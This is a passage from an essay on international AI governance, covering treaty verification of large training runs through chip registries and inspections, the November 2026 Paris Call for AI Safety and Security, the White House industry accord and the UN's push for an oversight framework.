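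AI companies also work across borders. A California company may rent chips in the Persian Gulf and employ researchers in London, so a treaty would have to specify which government declares the work. If some countries stayed out of the treaty, a company might move its training there. Building a large data center would take years and require a great deal of power, but copying a finished model abroad would take much less time.

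Inspectors could learn valuable secrets, and some inspectors would come from countries with competing AI companies. Chemical plants solved much of this problem by letting inspectors confirm specific facts without seeing everything. Doing the same may be harder for AI. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety, which found that more complex technologies required the two sides to work together and trust each other more, because sharing the technology could expose sensitive information.

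Companies can also lobby their government to reject or weaken a treaty, as American dye makers did in the 1920s, or help write it, as their successors did in the 1980s. AI companies have far more money than either group had. They can also make promises directly to foreign governments, which DuPont could hardly have done with the plutonium it made for the Army.

Private leadership matters least for agreements about what armed forces do. Klyman and Piliero point to the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which restricted dangerous maneuvers without limiting what ships either navy could build. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that only human beings should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Governments could agree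 to that without any AI company, because they own all the nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero also suggest adapting the naval agreement's advance warnings into notices of large training runs, but a government would need its companies' cooperation to provide them.

### A few companies and fewer suppliers

Private leadership would be a much bigger problem if hundreds of companies could train frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that international rules could focus on 5–10 of the world's largest companies. The AI supply chain is even more concentrated, with only one to three manufacturers at many steps. By comparison, each dual-use good on the list kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that coordinate their nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

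Frontier training is also hard to hide. Belfield projected that by 2030 the largest run could use 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. At the earlier estimate of about $41 billion a gigawatt, a campus of that size would cost roughly $205 billion.

The small number of chip suppliers is a good reply to the claim that AI is too scattered to control, but it helps control only new chips. Companies already own chips with the computing power of millions of H100s, and inspectors would have to find them. The number of suppliers can also grow, as Huawei's rise in China showed. Belfield acknowledges that the argument would be much weaker if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed, or if developers could spread training over many sites.

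### Checking a limit on training

Belfield's proposal copies much of the nuclear system, so it is a useful one to work through. Suppose a company plans a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's law. The checks would happen in stages, and governments would phase in the stricter ones over time:

1. **Before training,** the company tells its government about the run, what the model may be able to do, and how the company will test it and protect the weights. A regulator could eventually refuse permission.
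2. **During training,** auditors receive anonymized reports on how the largest data centers are using their chips. They also send coded challenges to random chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. Inspectors could visit to check that nobody has tampered with the chips.
3. **Before release,** independent evaluators test the model, and the regulator decides whether the company may release it.

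National regulators and auditors would do most of the oversight. An International AI Agency would monitor whether each country's regulatory system met common standards, and would later try out its own inspections. A second agreement would set up a registry with an identity number for every advanced chip. Countries without a certified system could not import these chips.

The company would not have to hide much computing power. An H100 working at about 40% of its peak speed does roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. That is 29 days on 100,000 chips, or 96 days on 30,000. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, so it could have finished such a run in about three months with less than 2% of its computing power.

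If the 30,000 chips were in the registry, inspectors could detect them with a small number of random checks. If they checked 200 of the 1.74 million chips at random, and could tell for certain whether each was working on an undeclared run, they would have a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 30,000.

The coded challenges don't give inspectors that certainty, because they show only whether a chip is busy, and a chip answering customers' questions is just as busy as one on a secret training run. Yonadav Shavit, whose work Belfield cites, has proposed that chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model weights they hold, which inspectors could compare with the developer's records of its declared training. That would reveal much more, but every chip would need a recording system that its owner could not disable.

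Random checks would also miss chips that nobody had registered, as nuclear inspectors missed the work Iraq hadn't declared. A company could use smuggled chips or ones it bought before the registry began. Older chips would matter less each year as they wore out or became obsolete, so a registry that started soon could cover most useful chips within several years. Chips made in a country outside the agreement would remain a problem.

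Even perfect accounting would measure computing power, not danger. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked alike, only one of which was banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, and experts on both sides could accept the result. AI has no comparable measurement that reveals a harmful model in advance. A company could obey the limit and still build something dangerous by using better algorithms or training an existing model further. I think a scheme like this could support an agreement to pause or cap the largest training runs, but it couldn't show that the models below the cap were safe.

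The threat of losing access to chips would also have the least effect on China, the country whose participation matters most, because China makes its own chips. Chinese leaders might see a system built on American and allied chips much as Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan.

### The Paris Call

Companies joined governments in a diplomatic agreement on November 9, 2026, when French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia).

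The declaration was open to new signatures, and the published lists of signatories soon differed. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out Sakana AI. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to have ways to shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. All signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating models and to sharing warnings about serious incidents.

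Much of the declaration's wording is weak. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk," and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident information would help. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text omits the word. No version specifies who would carry out inspections. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

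The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions. Epoch AI estimated the computing power of five leading developers. Only two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, were on the first lists, and they accounted for about 48% of the five companies' combined computing power at the end of 2025.

On September 29 the chief executives of Google and Meta joined leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI in signing a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding." It is not legally enforceable, according to Hürriyet Daily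 News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, though its text allows for turning the promises into law later.

All five leading developers signed the accord in Washington, but only two signed the one in Paris. This is weak evidence because the accords had different terms, but it suggests that the American companies care more about their own government's wishes than those of foreign governments. An international agreement would still need the US government's support.

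### The UN's one-year deadline

On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that companies that build AI must be held accountable, as companies in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had been.

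A secretary-general can't make states negotiate, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The United States and China can also veto any binding Security Council decision. A framework within a year is possible, but it would probably be voluntary.

Smaller countries may have more influence as customers. Macron proposed that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted countries to buy a model only if they could cut it off in an emergency. Such conditions could apply to American companies even if the United States signed no agreement. Barbados is too small a market to insist on this alone, but a large group of countries might succeed.

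### What company signatures add

Some promises are more useful from a company than from a government. A developer can build a shutdown mechanism or report a near miss today, while its government might need years to pass a law requiring either. A court might treat a broken promise as evidence of carelessness, much as it might have used the NIH guidelines against a biotechnology company. A company that has publicly accepted outside evaluation will also find it harder to argue that a law requiring such evaluation is unworkable.

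The other signatories of the Paris Call have no right to check whether a company is keeping its word. Guterres warned in September that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, impossible to verify and unevenly applied (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The Paris Call has the same weaknesses. A state that breaks a treaty may face sanctions or see its rivals abandon their limits too, whereas a company that breaks the Paris Call mainly risks bad publicity. A company that keeps its promises may lose ground to competitors that never made them.

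Companies could make their signatures more valuable by helping test verification before any treaty exists, as chemical companies did with their trial inspections. Microsoft signed the Paris Call and owns some of the world's largest data centers, so it could invite foreign inspectors to try the chip checks in one of them.
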